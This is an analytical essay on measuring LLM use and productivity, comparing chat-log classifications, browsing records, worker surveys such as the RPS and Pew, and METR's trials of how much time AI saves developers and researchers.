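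A few very large categories cause most of the mismatch. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats are classified as "edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task, and it makes up 0.1% of AI use in the survey. Bick and colleagues explain that O*NET defines most tasks by their purpose. A lawyer who edits a contract is preparing legal documents, and a scientist who edits a paper is writing up research. A classifier that has only the text, without the user's occupation, labels both as editing. As a result, the ten largest categories make up 46% to 61% of the chat data, compared with 22% of the survey data.

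This explanation is convincing, but the survey still undercounts editing, because it offered that option only to workers whose occupation lists it among its most important tasks. When earlier RPS waves asked about basic activities instead, writing came first, in line with OpenAI's results. The two sources seem to agree on much of what people do but label it differently. They also match better when tasks are compared by rank, which a few very large categories distort less. The rank correlations with the survey are 0.40 for OpenAI, 0.57 for Anthropic and 0.35 for Microsoft.

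Differences in labeling don't explain all of the disagreement. When Bick and colleagues merged the 332 categories into nine, the correlation with the survey rose to 0.58 for OpenAI's records and 0.56 for Anthropic's, but only to 0.20 for Microsoft's. Timing may explain part of the remaining disagreement, since they compared an Anthropic data release from March 2025 with survey waves that ran from August 2025 to May 2026.

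The labelling problem also casts doubt on one of the OpenAI study's more surprising results. Chatterji and colleagues linked messages to users' actual occupations and found that "making decisions and solving problems" ranked first or second in every occupation group with enough data. In August 2026, Deming still said that the same seven activities dominate AI use in nearly every occupation. People in very different jobs may use ChatGPT alike, but the classifier wasn't given their jobs, and the same pattern would appear if it tended to assign generic labels.

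### Who chooses which chatbot

Even if every conversation were labeled correctly, a company's usage records would cover only its own customers. Yin and Ogut (2026) calculated in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical work accounts for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of its business use, compared with 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations.

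Different chatbots also seem to attract people for different purposes. In the user survey behind *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Claude scored 4.00 out of 5 for technical tasks and Gemini scored 3.19. But only 43 people rated Claude, and its lead over ChatGPT could have been due to chance.

Economists use the share of chats related to each occupation to score its exposure to AI, then test whether employment in the exposed occupations has fallen since ChatGPT appeared. Yin and Ogut repeated one such test ten times, changing only the source of the chats. A standard increase in exposure was associated with a 0.12 percentage point fall in employment using the earliest release of Claude consumer data, and a 0.22 point fall using the latest. Replacing Claude's consumer data with its business data reversed the sign of the apparent effect in every release they could compare.

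They then reweighted the chats to match the US workforce, as a pollster does when a sample has too many graduates. Based on the figures above, each consumer conversation about computing would count about a ninth as much as before, and each one about food preparation nearly thirteen times as much. Reweighting shrank the estimated effect on employment by 93% with Anthropic's data, making it indistinguishable from zero, and by 42% with Microsoft's.

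Yin and Ogut's correction treats the occupation that a classifier assigns to a conversation as the user's occupation. For programmers this looks roughly right, because about 30% of respondents to Anthropic's user survey work in computing or mathematics, close to the share of conversations with that label. It fails badly for managers, who were 23% of respondents, while management tasks made up 4% of sessions. Managers may be more willing to answer surveys, or they may use Claude mostly for other things, as Anthropic suggests. Whatever the reason, reweighting by these labels would treat managers as rare on Claude when they are apparently common. Yin and Ogut's evidence that the choice of platform changes the answer is stronger than their estimate of what the answer should be.

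### What logs do better than surveys

Logs are far better than surveys at recording what users do from hour to hour. People ask Claude for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m. Few people could report such patterns in their own use to a pollster. Logs also reveal uses that a survey designer might not think to list. In Google's data, questions about government services and civic duties are almost twenty times as common as one would expect from the time Americans spend on such matters. Only logs can show how much of a task people hand over to the model, such as whether they work on a blog post with it over 13 rounds or give it a single instruction.

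### Browsing records

Browsing data don't depend on an AI company or on people's memories, and unlike chat logs they include people who never use a chatbot. Blank and colleagues used records from 2021 to 2024 from more than 200,000 US households that let the measurement company Comscore track their home computers in return for free software and similar rewards. Younger and richer households adopted ChatGPT faster, and the gaps were still widening.

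The records don't show what people typed, so the researchers inferred it from the sites visited within 30 minutes of ChatGPT. Compared with similar households that never used it, ChatGPT users were mostly studying, looking for jobs or researching something rather than browsing for fun. This fits OpenAI's logs, where guidance and information make up large shares of use. But the data exclude phones and work computers, and the households volunteered for tracking. Pew Research Center's (2025) browsing study had similar limits, since it covered web browsers but not apps and may have missed work devices.

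Blank and colleagues also estimated how adopting ChatGPT changes the rest of a household's browsing. Their estimate relies on the finding that households whose 2021 browsing overlapped more with what a chatbot can do were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. They concluded that adoption multiplies leisure browsing by about 4.5 and leaves time on productive sites unchanged, and inferred that ChatGPT roughly doubles people's efficiency at productive online tasks.

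This estimate needs more caution than the adoption figures. A typical increase in overlap (one standard deviation) added only 2.5 adopters per hundred households, so a rise of about 4% in average leisure browsing across all hundred would be enough to produce the result. The researchers adjusted for age, income, region and broad browsing habits, but if anything else made those households browse 4% more for fun, they would have counted the whole increase as an effect of ChatGPT.

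## How useful people say LLM products are, and how far to trust their answers

Blank and colleagues used browsing histories, which don't record what people think of ChatGPT, so they had to infer whether it makes people more efficient. Most researchers studying this question ask people directly.

In February 2026, Pew asked chatbot users whether the tools help or hurt various parts of their lives. Gottfried and colleagues report that 30% of US adults say chatbots help their productivity and 5% say chatbots hurt it. Those percentages are of all adults, including the 51% who don't use chatbots and weren't asked the question. Among users alone, the share who say chatbots help is 61% (30% divided by 49%), which matches the answers of the 2,605 users in the sample.

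| Effect on the user's | Helps | Neither | Hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 61% | 29% | 9% |
| Knowledge of what is going on | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| Creativity | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| Happiness | 16% | 74% | 9% |
| Relationships | 13% | 72% | 15% |

Users' answers differ enough between items to suggest that they didn't just choose "helps" for every one. But only 21% said chatbots help their productivity a lot. Another 40% chose "a little", which could mean five minutes a month or half an hour a day.

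### Hours saved

The RPS asks workers who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Workers choose from brackets that run from less than one hour to more than four. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate the total time saved at 1.4% of all US work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, the latest figure available.

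These percentages cover the whole workforce, including people who don't use AI and so save no time. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week. Dividing the 2.17% saving by that share shows that users saved about 5.5% of their hours on average, or 2.2 hours in a forty-hour week.

This step assumes that AI has no effect on the hours of people who don't use it, so it leaves out, for example, the time someone loses reading a colleague's padded, AI-written memo. Working back to 5.5% also assumes that users and non-users work equally long weeks. The top bracket, "more than four" hours, is open-ended, so someone has to decide how many hours it stands for.

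That decision matters quite a lot. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports answers to a nearly identical question from March 2026. A quarter of the previous week's users said they had saved less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four, and 15% more than four. Another 10% had saved nothing, and 3% had needed extra time. Using the middle of each bracket and a one-hour loss for the last group gives an average saving of about 1.9 hours if "more than four" means five hours and 2.6 if it means ten. The RPS figure of 2.2 hours falls between the two.

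In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 US workers in the summer of 2026. The 9% who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved. A further 24% reported saving at least one hour but less than eight. Counting only the minimum for each group, the average is 0.96 hours per worker, or 2.4% of a forty-hour week, which is above the RPS total. The RPS may understate what the heaviest users gain, because its brackets can't distinguish five hours from fifteen. But Lazer and colleagues used an opt-in sample, and a total this concentrated depends on relatively few answers. If 2% of respondents carelessly claimed ten hours, they would add 0.2 hours per worker, about a fifth of the 0.96-hour minimum.

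### Linking answers to usage records

In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying a random sample of Claude users. It matched about 9,700 respondents to their usage records, using up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June. It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. In the survey, 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in the scope of their work and 69% in its quality, while 27% said AI had saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought.

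Ordinary surveys ask people to report both how they use a tool and what they get out of it, so an enthusiast may exaggerate both. Anthropic links survey answers to records of how people use Claude, which lets it compare opinions with behaviour. People who hand Claude whole tasks with little further input were more likely to say that AI had raised the market value of their skills, but about as likely as everyone else to say they were learning more. Anthropic admits that this doesn't rule out a loss of skill, since people are judging their own learning.

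Linking can't confirm the 86%, however, because the records show what people asked Claude to do but not how long they would have taken without it. The linked respondents are also atypical, as only 12% are women and people with computing jobs are heavily overrepresented. Weighting could correct for those traits, but not for the five-session minimum, which removes most people who tried Claude and gave up. The 86% is therefore best read as the opinion of committed users.

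Anthropic's interviews are similarly limited because they included only its own customers. In December 2025, it used an automated interviewer to question 81,000 Claude users, who reported large productivity gains but also worried about losing their jobs. The worry was greatest among early-career workers and in the occupations where Claude does the most work. Automation let Anthropic conduct thousands of times as many interviews as Rethink Priorities, which conducted 19.

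### Scientists, programmers and AI researchers

Surveys of particular professions find much larger time savings. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, about three times the RPS figure for workers who use AI, and said they put most of that time back into research. The scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

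Hall also reports that, of the scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If respondents didn't subtract this from their estimates, a scientist who reports saving seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has gained about five and a quarter hours. Some of the gain may also be held up at the testing stage, since 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

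Chat records capture only part of this checking. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, asking the chatbot to clarify, check or revise its output. If a scientist reran the analysis by hand instead, the chat log would not show it. In the accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but that is a forecast by people who had signed up for the product.

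The most detailed survey of programmers and AI researchers comes from METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. Their median estimates were that AI made their work 3 times as fast and made what they produced 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded.

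Gains in speed and gains in value can differ because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quick. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of the week on analysis, at the same pace as before, and 10 hours using AI to build data dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Without AI, that week's output would have taken 120 hours instead of 40, so the speed gain is threefold. But the researcher would never have spent 90 hours on dashboards. If the dashboards are worth about as much as 20 hours of analysis, the week's work is worth 50 hours of analysis instead of 40, so its value has risen 1.25 times.

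Even the lower estimates for value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Seven respondents answered ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look up the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group.

There is less evidence from inside AI companies. According to METR, Anthropic's published surveys of its staff had fewer than 20 respondents for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 130 for Claude Mythos. METR recommends that companies instead ask managers or productivity researchers, whose answers might be less biased than those of individual staff.

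### Belief against the clock

METR's employees had a particular reason to be modest. In early 2025, METR had run a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each, and the developers recorded how long they took. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed AI had cut their time by about a fifth, so they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

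That result is weak evidence about today's tools. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

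METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this reluctance by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot measures how much the newer model improves on the older one, but it can't measure the total benefit of AI or whether people have become better at estimating it.

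There is no obvious reason why people's estimates of the time AI saves them should have become more accurate as models improved. Someone who does a job with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it. The time spent writing prompts, waiting and correcting mistakes is easy to forget because it comes in small pieces, while a finished draft that appears in seconds is memorable. Better models may need fewer corrections, but people also do the work by hand less often, so they have fewer reminders of how long it takes.

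Still, there is little evidence of how large the error is. METR knows of only one study that compared estimates with experimental results for the same people and the same measure, its own trial of 16 developers. In other research, surveys have tended to find larger gains than experiments. But most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better tools could explain part of the difference.

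### What happens to the saved time

Even when people accurately estimate the hours they save, those savings may not lead to more output or higher pay. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time on average. The researchers detected no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

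The study rules out a quick and sizeable effect on pay from the chatbots of that time, but the reported time savings may still have been real. An employee on a fixed salary who finishes a report an hour early may check it again, start something else or take a longer break, and none of these would change that year's pay records. The surveys also predate the agents that many people now use.

Some employers now seem to expect more work in the time AI saves. Lazer and colleagues found that where almost everyone uses AI, 66% of workers say their employer has expected more work from them since it became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. Demanding employers may also push AI hardest, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

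### Estimating savings from conversations

AI companies can have a model read conversations and estimate the time saved, rather than rely on users' estimates. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic had Claude judge how long each task in a set of conversations would have taken a person without AI. From the results, they calculated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over the next decade.

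Anthropic later repeated the exercise with conversations from November 2025. It estimated that Claude made tasks 9 times faster when the request took a high-school education to understand, and 12 times faster when the request took a college degree. But by Claude's own assessment, it succeeded at only 66% of the college-level tasks. After allowing for failures, Anthropic reduced its productivity estimate to 1.2 points for tasks in the chat product and 1.0 for those through the API.

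These speed-ups are hard to reconcile with workers' own estimates. The FRED Blog reports that generative AI assists 6.3% of US work hours and that workers estimate it saves 2.2% of work hours. So work that now takes 6.3 hours would otherwise have taken about 8.5, which makes it 1.3 times faster. Much of the gap probably comes from work done outside the chat. For example, if a report takes five hours, including two of drafting, and Claude cuts the drafting to ten minutes, that step is 12 times faster. But with the other three hours and half an hour of checking, the whole report takes three hours and forty minutes, which is only 1.4 times faster.

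A transcript includes the drafting but usually not the checking. It also omits tasks people didn't give Claude because they expected it to fail. Anthropic acknowledges this selection, which helps explain why Claude appeared to succeed on half of the chat tasks that would take a person 19 hours, while the same model's limit was about two hours on METR's fixed tests. These estimates therefore use a model's guess, instead of the user's, about how long the work would take without AI, and they cover a selection of tasks that favours Claude.

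### Comparing one answer with another

Exaggerated answers can still be useful for comparisons. If everyone overstates the time they save by half, true savings of two and four hours are reported as three and six, and the second is still double the first. Some of the differences in the surveys look believable, such as the one in Lazer and colleagues' data, where 74% of workers in information and technology say AI saves them at least an hour a week, compared with 20% in hospitality and service jobs.

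Usage data also lend some support to people's reports of saving time. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Saves Workers Up to an Hour a Day, OpenAI Report Finds* describes OpenAI's 2025 report on business customers, which put the saving at 40 to 60 minutes per employee per day. According to The Decoder, users who reported saving more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits (OpenAI's unit of paid use) as those who reported no saving. These answers therefore bear some relation to behaviour, though heavy use doesn't prove that anyone saved time.

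The total time saving in the RPS rose by about half between late 2024 and mid-2026, but nearly all of the increase came from more people using AI. In late 2024, the saving was 1.4% of all hours, and Bick and colleagues found that 27% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week. That works out at 5.2% of each user's hours, against 5.5% now, even though the models improved enormously in the meantime. Newer users may save less than early ones and pull down the average, and the open-ended top bracket could hide growth among the heaviest users.

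METR's respondents described much faster progress. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable a year later. They are more technical than most workers, so they may really have gained more. But they gave both figures in the same survey and may have remembered the earlier benefit as smaller than it was, whereas the RPS asks only about the previous week. METR's respondents also predicted 2.5 times for March 2027, and METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would let it compare that forecast with what they report then.
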